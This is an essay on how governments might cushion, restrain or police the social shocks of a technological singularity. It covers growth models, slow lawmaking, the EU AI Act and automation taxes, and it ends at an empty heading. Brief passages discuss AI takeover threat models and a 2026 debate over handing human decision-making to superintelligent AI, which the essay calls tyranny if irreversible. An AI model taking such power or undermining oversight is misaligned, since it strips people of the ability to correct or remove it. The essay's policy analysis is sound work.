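# Government control of the social shocks of a technological singularity, and the risk of stagnation or tyranny

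## What a singularity would be and what shocks it could bring

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more capable than people make technology change faster than human institutions have ever had to adapt. The most commonly proposed cause is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next. If this happened, work, income, security and the balance of power could change within a few years. Governments would have to decide how much of that change to steer and what powers to use.

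### Where the idea comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. The earliest known use of the word for technology comes from a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann, which his friend Ulam (1958) recalled in an obituary, *John von Neumann*. The conversation was about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave the idea one sentence and did not describe a mechanism, give a date or mention thinking machines.

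In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for a singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that some later quotations omit. Good nevertheless wanted the machine built early, and claimed in his opening sentence that human survival depended on it.

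The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the idea. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge expected rapid change afterwards, by analogy with evolution. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test ideas in their heads instead of in the world. Machines that ran such tests faster still would open a similar gap over people. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he doubted that governments could stop it.

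Other writers then gave the word other meanings. Sandberg (2009) counted nine in use in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, including, confusingly, the moment when growth begins to slow.

### Speed, superintelligence and unpredictability

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify the idea by inviting 34 people to criticize Vinge's version, and 13 did. Hanson (1998) published their comments with Vinge's replies in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and two weeks of open argument on a mailing list followed.

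The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, pointed out that "the singularity" covered at least three separate claims. He called them Verticality (technical change becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (minds far more capable than ours come to exist) and Unpredictability (nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but one could be true without the others. Bostrom imagined a world with molecular manufacturing, in which machines assemble objects atom by atom, but without superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast by today's standards, but people would still need years to design most of the complicated things the machines could make. Bostrom would not have called this a singularity.

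What governments could do about a singularity depends partly on how predictable its effects are. Bostrom took the claim of unpredictability to mean that knowledge of the world after a singularity is impossible, not just that we happen to lack it. If that were true, there would be no reason to try to steer events, since nobody could anticipate the effect of any present action. Bostrom doubted it. He thought, for example, that competing agents would still respond to economic incentives, however clever they were. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that a prediction can be useful without being certain. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. Hanson thought the future would become gradually harder to foresee, whereas Vinge had described a point beyond which nothing could be foreseen. Vinge replied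 with the milder claim that progress driven by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress.

Hanson disputed how fast Good's loop would run. The loop runs away if an engineer who becomes 1% smarter finds the next 1% no harder to get. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Teachers put the most valuable concepts early in the curriculum, and the gains from further schooling eventually fall off. Average IQ scores rose through the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers made chip designers far more productive, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at about the same pace because chips had become harder to design. Hanson also thought that many writers mistook a one-time gain for faster growth. Cheaper calculation lowers some costs and so raises world output once, but output need not grow faster from then on.

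A little mathematics helps to locate the disagreement. Among the growth models that Sandberg reviewed is one in which the stock of knowledge X grows according to

dX/dt = gX^φ

where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, knowledge grows by a steady percentage. If φ is below 1, the percentage falls over time. If φ is above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising, and X becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose that knowledge is growing at 10% a year today. With φ equal to 1, it doubles about every seven years. With φ equal to 2, the equation reaches infinity in ten years.

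Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Sandberg thinks something outside the model would intervene first, though the blow-up may still mark an abrupt change of regime. Good's loop, at full strength, is the case where φ exceeds 1, and Hanson's examples suggest that rising difficulty keeps φ down. However, a trained scientist takes decades to produce, while a trained program can be copied with only another machine to run it on, and Sandberg concluded that growth would probably become extremely rapid if minds could be copied in this way. The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the best-known philosophical defenses of the hypothesis still rest on growth assumptions with too little support.

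Max More, another philosopher among the thirteen, had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that a sudden leap in intelligence would follow. He observed that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet used it to make anyone much smarter. A very fast thinker would still have to wait for the results of experiments. Even a mind well beyond ours would need money and the cooperation of companies and ordinary people before it could change much. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains appeared, because they first had to reorganize around them. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with large gains in intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries. Vinge still thought a sudden transition more likely, but he agreed that a slow one would be much safer and said he hoped for it.

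### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

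AI's ability to invent new methods seems to be improving more slowly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain, with thousands of dollars of experiments to draw on.

Several people who run AI companies think the singularity has started. Sam Altman of OpenAI said so in July 2026, though he described a continuing curve with no single tipping point. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and said humanity was in the foothills of the singularity. Bostrom's distinctions are useful here because people can agree on the facts about 2026 and still disagree about what to call a singularity.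 A model that leads a quarter of one company's research, with people supervising, has started Good's loop, but it does not yet drive technical change as a whole.

### Four kinds of shock

A social shock is a large, fast change in work, income, security or power that existing institutions cannot handle. A singularity could bring at least four kinds.

One shock is the loss of work and income. Vinge pointed to software for computer-aided design and symbolic mathematics, which by 1993 had taken over much of the drudgery in engineering. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. Earlier automation also destroyed jobs, but new ones appeared elsewhere. In 1998 Vinge said the symptom to watch for was unemployment that persisted after people had had time to move to other sectors. A draftsman who loses his job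 to a design program can retrain, but he is much worse off if a program can also do any job he retrains for more cheaply.

Another possible shock is that mass harm becomes easier to inflict. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists biological weapons and drone swarms among the dangers that rapid research could bring. To make an engineered pathogen today, a group needs equipment, materials and people with rare skills. The shortage of skilled people willing to help gives some protection, which a machine that supplied the skill would remove. The novelist David Brin raised a similar worry in 1998, when he wrote that the means of mass destruction were spreading from nations to groups and individuals.

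Power could also shift suddenly, between countries or within one. Vinge imagined two states with rival military programs to build a superhuman intelligence, each convinced that whoever finished first would win for good. As they spied on each other, the race would come down to its last few hours, and both sides would take enormous risks. The size of the winner's advantage is open to dispute. Anders Sandberg, who also took part in the symposium, recalled that the United States had nuclear weapons first and still could not stop others from building them. He argued that one owner could dominate everyone else only if the technology were practically unstoppable and the owner had a long lead, a way to detect rivals and the will to use the advantage even against desperate opponents. MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously both a takeover by AI systems themselves and one by the people who control them.

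The last kind of shock is less dramatic but could make all the others worse. Institutions may face more decisions than they can make. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect AI to pack a century of technical change into a decade, imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a quite different course, "filled with far more risks".

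### What it would mean to control them

A government could prevent a shock, absorb it so that it ruins few people, or contain it so that the trouble does not spread. Which of these makes sense depends on the shock. A state can absorb a wave of unemployment by paying people who lose their jobs, but it is much harder to absorb a pandemic designed to kill.

Controlling a shock "fully" also requires a higher success rate for some shocks than for others. A benefit program that reaches 95% of the people who lose their work has failed the other 5%, but most of us would say it had largely succeeded. If the police catch 95% of the people who try to release a lethal pathogen, the rest may still cause a catastrophe.

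Governments have three broad means of control. Cushioning lets a technology spread while reducing or sharing the losses, through transfers, taxes or slower adoption. Restraint slows, limits or stops development, for instance by restricting compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run AI systems. Preventive policing means watching people closely enough to stop a dangerous act before it happens. Broadly, it tries to contain the dangers that restraint has not prevented.

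All of these require a state that can carry out its decisions, and some require a very intrusive one. This raises the possibility of tyranny, meaning rule that those who live under it cannot effectively contest, limit or remove. Even a mild and competent government would be a tyranny in this sense if nobody could ever vote it out, resist it or leave it. Machines might also weaken an ordinary check on rulers, their need for other people's labor. Vinge reported a remark by Eric Drexler, the theorist of molecular manufacturing, that governments with powerful enough technology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

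Stasis is a lasting halt or near-halt in technical, economic or political change that those in power impose or protect. Vinge thought that if machine intelligence proved impossible, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s, and people would enjoy a golden age that was also an end of progress. That plateau would not be stasis, because no one in power would have imposed or protected it. It would become stasis if a government banned research that might end the plateau and kept the ban to protect its own position.

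Lock-in is a state of affairs, good or bad, that has become nearly impossible to reverse. Bostrom described something close to this in 1998, suggesting that the future might contain several "tracks", each set by the values of whoever creates the first superintelligence, and that once events were on one track they would follow it to the end. Tyranny and stasis can each exist without lock-in, as the many fallen dictatorships show. A secure constitutional democracy could also be locked in, and its founders' mistakes would then be just as hard to correct.

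In 1998, Brin saw three ways forward: some form of singularity, self-destruction, or a retreat into a more traditional society that discourages exploration that might lead to either. Governments face a similar dilemma. If they do too little, the shocks may bring poverty, mass death or a seizure of power, and frightened people may accept a tyrant who promises order. But a government with enough power to rule all of that out will also have enough to oppress its citizens or stop progress, perhaps permanently.

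## Why fast change outruns lawmaking

Even a government that has decided to cushion, restrain or police a new technology can act too late, because it works mostly through rules that take years to make. If a singularity sped up technology but not legislatures, laws would increasingly take effect after the machines they covered had gone out of use.

### From a new technology to a working rule

Before a rule changes anyone's behavior, a government has to notice the technology, understand what it does, agree on a response, pass a law, hire people to apply it and enforce it against those who resist. It can lose time at every step. Companies develop products in private, and the first harms tend to look like isolated complaints. Researchers cannot measure a product's effects until people have used it for a while. Agreement comes slowly when the companies that would bear the cost are organized and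 the people who would benefit are not. The bill then competes with other business for the legislature's limited time. Once it passes, an agency has to recruit specialists who could earn far more in the industry, and the first company it fines may fight the case in court for years.

Some of the delay is deliberate, because notice periods and consultations give people time to object before a decision binds them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example from the pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because it must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

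Other delays have built up without anyone choosing the total. In a May 2026 essay for their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that decades of extra procedure and "veto points", where a single actor can block a decision, have weakened state capacity in the United States, meaning the government's ability to carry out its decisions. They agree with people who expect superintelligence soon on several modest measures, such as outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and were still waiting for federal action on them. By early December, members of Congress had proposed several laws on the most advanced AI, but Congress had not passed any of them.

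The European Union started early and wanted to act, but its AI Act still took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before the European Parliament had settled its position, and negotiators later added a chapter on such models. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Providers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2, 2026. Since then it has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,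 whichever is higher.

Part of that time was a grace period for companies to prepare. Even so, when the law was proposed, the best-known language model was GPT-3, which mostly continued whatever text a user gave it. By the time the Commission could fine anyone, AI agents were doing a day's programming on their own. Meanwhile, the duties on high-risk uses, the original core of the law, had been delayed. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

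### Lawmaking at ten times the old pace

Suppose technology changes ten times as fast as it used to, but lawmaking does not speed up. If a law takes three years to make, technology will change as much in that time as it used to in thirty years. It is as if legislators had begun writing an internet law in 1995, with dial-up modems in mind, and it had taken effect in 2025, when people were using smartphones and chatbots. Over the five and a quarter years from the AI Act's proposal to its enforcement, there would have been more than fifty years' worth of change at the old pace. To limit the change to three years' worth, a legislature would have to finish its work in less than four months.

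MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that human thought and institutional schedules would not speed up along with the machines. If everything sped up equally, the pace would not matter, because the same events would happen faster. They compare the mismatch to living through the past century's technical change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The estimate of a century of progress in about a decade starts from how fast research effort grows. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability has been falling roughly tenfold a year, while the stock of hardware to run models on has been growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let the number of AI researchers of fixed ability grow 25-fold a year. That is an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the human growth rate, though it does not mean that science would go 600 times faster.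 This growth hardly matters while AI contributes little to research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, it accounts for most of the growth in total research effort.

Extra effort does not bring progress in proportion. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and the easy discoveries go first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a standard growth model:

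growth rate of technology = α S^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. λ is set at 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers raises technology's growth rate by only about 68%. β is set at 2.4, so each doubling of technology cuts that rate to about a fifth unless effort rises. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort, so 4% more effort a year sustains growth of 1.25%. Growth ten times as fast would require effort to jump about 21.5-fold at first and then grow by 40% a year, a total increase of roughly 600-fold over ten years.

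The acceleration in this model comes from the number of new researchers, so it does not require φ to exceed 1, as the runaway equation that Sandberg reviewed did. The model sets φ at −1.4, which already accounts for Hanson's point about rising difficulty. In the conservative scenario, power shortages stop training runs from growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, yet research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow physical experiments, and the projected growth far exceeds that.

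The margin depends on some large assumptions. The fast decade begins only once AI can do nearly all the mental work of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this will probably happen within two decades and could happen much sooner. Epoch AI's October 2026 test suggests that inventing new training methods is one of the abilities AI still lacks. The estimate also assumes that governments and companies do not agree to slow down.

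The need to run experiments one after another may be a bigger problem for the estimate. If many experiments depend on earlier ones, adding researchers eventually helps very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse include a model of this kind in a footnote. In it, the ten-million-fold increase raises growth to only slightly more than ten times its present rate, before any allowance for rising difficulty, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

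So I would not treat a tenfold speed-up as a forecast, but a much smaller one would still leave lawmakers in trouble. At three times the old pace, the world would have gone through almost sixteen years' worth of change between the AI Act's proposal and its arrival. The speed-up would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress in fields that need long trials, such as drug development. The fastest change would also tend to come where the law requires the fewest approvals, since a company generally needs a regulator's permission to sell a new drug but not to release a new program.

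### What lawmakers cannot know in time

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard for governments to act earlier. When a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but does not know enough about the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much else depends on the technology that "control has become costly and slow". The philosopher Marvin Croy recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. By the time later generations could see the damage, they had built their lives around the car.

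Faster change makes the dilemma worse. If a technology's harms become clear ten years after its launch and it becomes entrenched after twenty, lawmakers have ten years in which they know what is wrong and can still fix it easily. If both happen ten times faster, lawmakers have one year, and a law that takes three years to make will come after the technology is entrenched.

Collingridge's main remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at little expense. The AI Act applies this in a small way by letting the Commission change, without a new law, the amount of training compute above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), point out that Collingridge also had less famous remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a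 few huge ones that depend on specialized infrastructure. The largest AI models depend on such infrastructure.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that someone who could not predict anything would not know how much of it to buy. In 1908, for example, nobody could have put a price on monitoring air pollution. He also thinks Collingridge exaggerated our ignorance. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of the first cars, and most technologies fall in between. That seems right about AI too. Legislators in 2021 could not have described ChatGPT, but they could have guessed that language models would improve and that people would use them for many things.

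Even with a perfect forecast of what machines could do, a regulator would not know how they would change a particular clinic or factory. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central planning, that the knowledge a planner needs exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. A central authority can collect statistics, but to compile them it has to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other ways that may matter for the decision. If the main economic problem is to adapt quickly to changing circumstances, Hayek argued, decisions have to be made by the people who know those circumstances, not by a board that first gathers all the facts and then issues orders. Fast change strengthens his argument, because the facts go out of date while the board is still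 gathering them.

Hayek was arguing against planning, however, and many laws require much less knowledge than a plan does. A legislature can ban the release of a deadly pathogen without knowing much about local conditions, though it would need to know a great deal to decide which tasks in which hospitals machines should take over. AI is unusual in that a few companies hold much of the knowledge about what the newest models can do, so a government that could make them share it would learn a lot, but not everything. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their May essay, argues that AI brings risks that even its developers do not know about.

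### Slow adoption may give governments time

In the example of the shrinking window, everything about the technology sped up. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that this will not happen. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. A new capability has to become a reliable product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations, laws and habits have to change around it. Each stage has its own limit on speed, and a more capable model does not remove the limits on the later stages. Factory owners, for instance, had to reorganize their plants before they benefited from electric power.

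Narayanan and Kapoor also think people confuse access with use. In a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan cited 2024 estimates that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor added that nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. If benefits and harms come from use, governments can watch what happens and respond as adoption spreads.

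This view has some historical support. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, the engineer Masoud Makrehchi (2025) lists upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet and finds that societies eventually brought all of them under some kind of governance. But this often took decades, as it did with the printing press, and a singularity might not allow that much time. By Makrehchi's proposed test, AI is following the old pattern if labor markets, schools and law adapt within years, but may not be if change overwhelms them within months.

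Slow adoption is a good reason to expect some warning before a shock to jobs, but a much weaker reason to be calm about deliberate harm. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. A hospital may need years to work a new model into its routines, but a criminal can use the same model to attack the hospital on the day of release.

AI companies may be another exception. They employ expert users, can change their own routines without asking anyone, and gain directly from faster research. The steep rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research during 2026 is the company's own estimate, but it concerns the activity that would drive an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the laboratory to hold AI back even if it learns to improve itself, but they acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their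 whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it does.

Institutions too slow to adopt AI overnight will also be too slow to regulate it overnight, so their slowness is only partly reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor mention, for example, that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost.

### Governments can hurry in an emergency

In 2020 governments showed that they could act within days when they didn't have to spend years establishing that there was a problem. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on March 19, and it became law on March 25. The US Congress approved about $2 trillion in relief on March 27, two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency.

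Much of this speed came from letting ministers and officials decide. The regulations that confined people in England to their homes took effect on March 26 under a 1984 act, and the House of Commons did not debate them until May. On March 30 Hungary's parliament allowed Viktor Orbán's government to rule by decree with no fixed end date. Some such powers outlast the emergency. The American relief package is a partial exception because Congress voted on it in detail, but spending money is easier to agree on in a crisis than restricting people.

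Governments are tempted to take the same shortcut with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient, for instance by helping hospitals and power grids defend against AI-assisted hacking. But that requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they admit that the US government is not known for being good at these. A president can use the Defense Production Act to direct private industry without any of them. Narayanan has warned that many proposed defenses against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power, and so make society less resilient.

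Emergency procedures shorten the time needed to agree and legislate, but they do much less to shorten the time needed to understand a problem. In 2020 governments faced a familiar kind of threat, and they used laws, hospitals and payment systems that they had built up over decades. If a technology caused a new kind of harm, an executive could act within hours and still do the wrong thing.

### Using AI to keep up

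Governments could use AI to respond to the problems it causes. AI could read incident reports as they arrive, draft bills, model their effects, and check whether companies comply. It could also do some of the work that agencies struggle to hire specialists for. If AI speeds up science, it might speed up government just as much.

A process cannot finish sooner than its slow parts allow. Suppose a law takes one year to research and draft, then two years of consultation, bargaining and votes. If AI does the first part overnight, the law still takes two years, and at the tenfold pace those two years bring as much change as twenty did before. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that superintelligent advisers might help a great deal, but that the speed of human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how quickly decisions could be made. To keep up, a government would have to let AI make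 some of the decisions.

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about ceding control to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to such systems, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

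Amodei's distinction is sensible but hard to apply to government work. Checking a company's safety records looks like a task, while choosing which companies to check and how much risk to tolerate is closer to governing. An agency that has handed over the checking will feel pressure to hand over these choices too, because its staff can no longer keep up with the results, and a government could give away a great deal of power this way without deciding to.

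The writer Ruxandra Teslo calls the full transfer of authority to AI "Handover". EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (November 2026) reports that an engineer at an AI lab told her he expected human authority to disappear after superintelligence, and that he preferred this to extinction. Teslo replies that people who had given up oversight could not know whether the system still served their interests, and that a permanent transfer would leave later generations no say. A transfer that people could not reverse would be tyranny in the sense used here, even if the machines looked after everyone well.

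A legislature could try to make the decisions itself and delegate only their execution. It might agree in advance that a regulator's software will suspend any model that fails a certain safety test, with a human panel to hear appeals. The suspension could then happen in minutes. But legislators would have to choose the test before they knew how the technology would go wrong, which is Collingridge's problem again. And at ten times the old pace, a test that once stayed useful for three years would be out of date in less than four months.

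## Cushioning the loss of work and income

Governments have more practice absorbing job losses than the other shocks of a singularity. They can slow automation so that fewer people lose their jobs at once, or they can let it spread and pay the people who lose work. Slowing it helps mainly if there are other jobs to move to. The money for payments is harder to raise when wages are shrinking, because governments depend heavily on taxing wages.

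### Why speed does harm of its own

Suppose machines will eventually do 40 of the 100 jobs in an occupation, and about 3% of the workers leave each year anyway because they retire or find other work. If the change takes twenty years, about 46 of the original 100 workers will have left, which more than covers the loss. If it takes two years, only about six will have left, and employers will dismiss about 34. The change has to take about 17 years for departures alone to cover the loss.

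A fast change is also harder on the people who are dismissed. All 34 look for work at about the same time, with the same skills, and compete for the same openings and retraining places. They have had little time to save. A slow change also gives the next generation time to adjust, because a 15-year-old can decide not to become a bookkeeper, while a bookkeeper of 55 may never find another job that pays as well.

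The 3% is realistic. In *Optimal Gradualism* (2024), Lehr and Restrepo estimated that 2.7% of American workers in routine jobs disrupted by automation moved to unaffected work each year. For workers in industries disrupted by Chinese imports, the figure was 1.8%. They inferred these rates from pay. By 2007, people who had held routine jobs in 1985 earned about 16% less than similar workers who had started in other jobs, a gap that would have been much smaller if they could have moved easily. Retirement removes roughly another 2% a year. With both kinds of departure, the occupation in the example would take about eleven years to shrink without dismissals.

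### Jobs and AI so far

Up to 2025, AI had not caused a general loss of jobs, though young workers showed signs of trouble. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) studied the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

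This looks like the gentle version of the example, in which employers shrink by not replacing people who leave. That protects those who already have jobs but makes it harder for newcomers to find work. AI may not be the only cause, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose.

Other studies from 2025 found little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. It ruled out an average effect of more than 1% on either. The Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the American labor market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. All these data predate the agents of 2026, so they are better evidence that adoption was slow than that it will stay slow.

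### Taxing automation while people find other work

Lehr and Restrepo asked whether a government should slow automation down even if it eventually makes everyone better off. In their model, workers start out alike but in separate occupations. A machine arrives that can do the work of some occupations, and it gets cheaper over time. Workers in those occupations gradually leave, and until they do, the machine sets their pay:

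wage = (1 + tax) / productivity of the machine

If a machine can do a day's work for $100, no employer will pay a person more than $100 for it. A 10% tax on the machine raises that limit to $110, so it helps workers who are still stuck in the occupation and brings in revenue.

For a single occupation, and leaving aside the effect on everyone else's wages, the best tax at any moment is

tax = (W / M) × (V − 1) × E

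W is the total pay of the workers who remain, and M is spending on the machines. V is how much an extra dollar is worth to one of those workers compared with the average person. E is the percentage by which their wage falls when the use of machines rises by 1%. Early on, many workers remain and companies spend little on machines, so the tax is high. As workers leave and the machines spread, W/M shrinks towards zero, so the tax does too.

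For American routine jobs from the mid-1980s, the formula gives a starting tax of 7% to 16%, depending on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks with one another. In the scenario with the lowest tax, the rate falls from 7% to 2.5% by 2010. If workers can save, the best policy holds the machines back completely for the first four or five years, which amounts to announcing them in advance. Without any tax, the affected workers lose the equivalent of 1% to 3% of their consumption, while everyone else gains 8%. The tax turns the workers' loss into a gain and reduces everyone else's gain by one or two percentage points.

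Lehr and Restrepo apply the same model to Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by about 45 percentage points between 1990 and 1992. They calculate that such a sudden change would have been justified if about 20% of the workers in the exposed industries had moved each year, but only about 3% did.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, support a similar tax for a different reason. In their model, the government would tax automation even if it did not care about inequality. A displaced worker expects her pay to recover once she has found and learned a new job, but she cannot borrow much against that future pay, so a dollar now is worth far more to her than a dollar in ten years. Companies compare present and future profits at the market interest rate, which does not reflect her greater need for money now, so they automate too early.

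In their simulation of the American economy since 1980, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without a tax and in 22 years with the best tax. The tax begins at about 5%, rises to around 7% over a decade and falls close to zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19%, and later generations lose 0.08%. Overall welfare rises by only 0.20%, but the tax removes more than half of the welfare gap that automation opens between the two groups of workers.

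The alternative is to let companies automate and have the government compensate the workers directly. Lehr and Restrepo agree that this would be better if the government could identify the right people. But officials cannot easily tell whether someone earns little because of automation, an ordinary business failure or a lack of effort. The American program for workers displaced by trade needs its own bureaucracy to certify them. Its payments rose by less than a cent for every dollar of pay that workers lost to trade. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that wage supplements would cost about $1.1 trillion if they were to help displaced workers as much as their tax would, compared with $27.6 billion for the trade program's 2022 budget on the same basis.

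Both models describe a change that took decades and left plenty of other work. A faster change strengthens the case for a tax up to a point, and Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains when the pay gap between the two groups opened faster than it did in reality. But if machines took over most occupations at once, workers would have few others to move to, so the extra time a tax gave them would be of little help.

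Neither result justifies slowing invention. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that if automation technology had improved half as fast, welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even with no tax in place. Slower invention protects the same wages as a tax but raises no revenue and leaves everyone with worse machines.

### Waiting to learn what a technology does

A government might also delay adoption because it does not yet know how much harm a technology will do. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology that can raise growth in every sector but may prove disastrous, for example through mass unemployment, disinformation or cyberattacks. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot abandon it, much as schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots after learning that they harm students. Each year without a disaster makes one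 less likely, so it is better to adopt slowly at first and faster later.

In the main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is the disastrous kind, in which case disaster strikes after 20 years on average. The estimated chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. If disaster strikes, half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the harm in each is between one and five times its output. The best policy then spreads adoption over about 40 years if the technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, and over almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

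A more capable technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage when it goes wrong, and when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years gives up comparatively little. In sectors where the possible harm is smaller than the output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

Companies left to themselves would adopt too early, because other people bear part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman would charge each sector a tax equal to the expected harm to others. As a share of the sector's output, it is

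tax = p × s × H / (r − g)

where p is the chance that the disaster strikes this year, s is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and H is the yearly harm to others, also as a share of output. The technology's growth rate is g, and r is the rate at which the government discounts the future, here 4%. At the start, p is 1% and s is 50%. If the harm to others equals the sector's whole output, the tax is 36% with growth of 2.6%. With growth of 3.8% it is 250%, which amounts to a ban.

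These numbers are too sensitive to set a real tax by. The formula also stops working once growth reaches 4%, because the future then has infinite weight, and anyone who expects a singularity expects growth far above that. The reasoning about irreversible harm may still hold, but it assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves question that assumption. If learning comes mainly from use, some early adoption is worth the risk. They also say that faster adoption might be best if other rules could prevent misuse.

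### What a government would have to know

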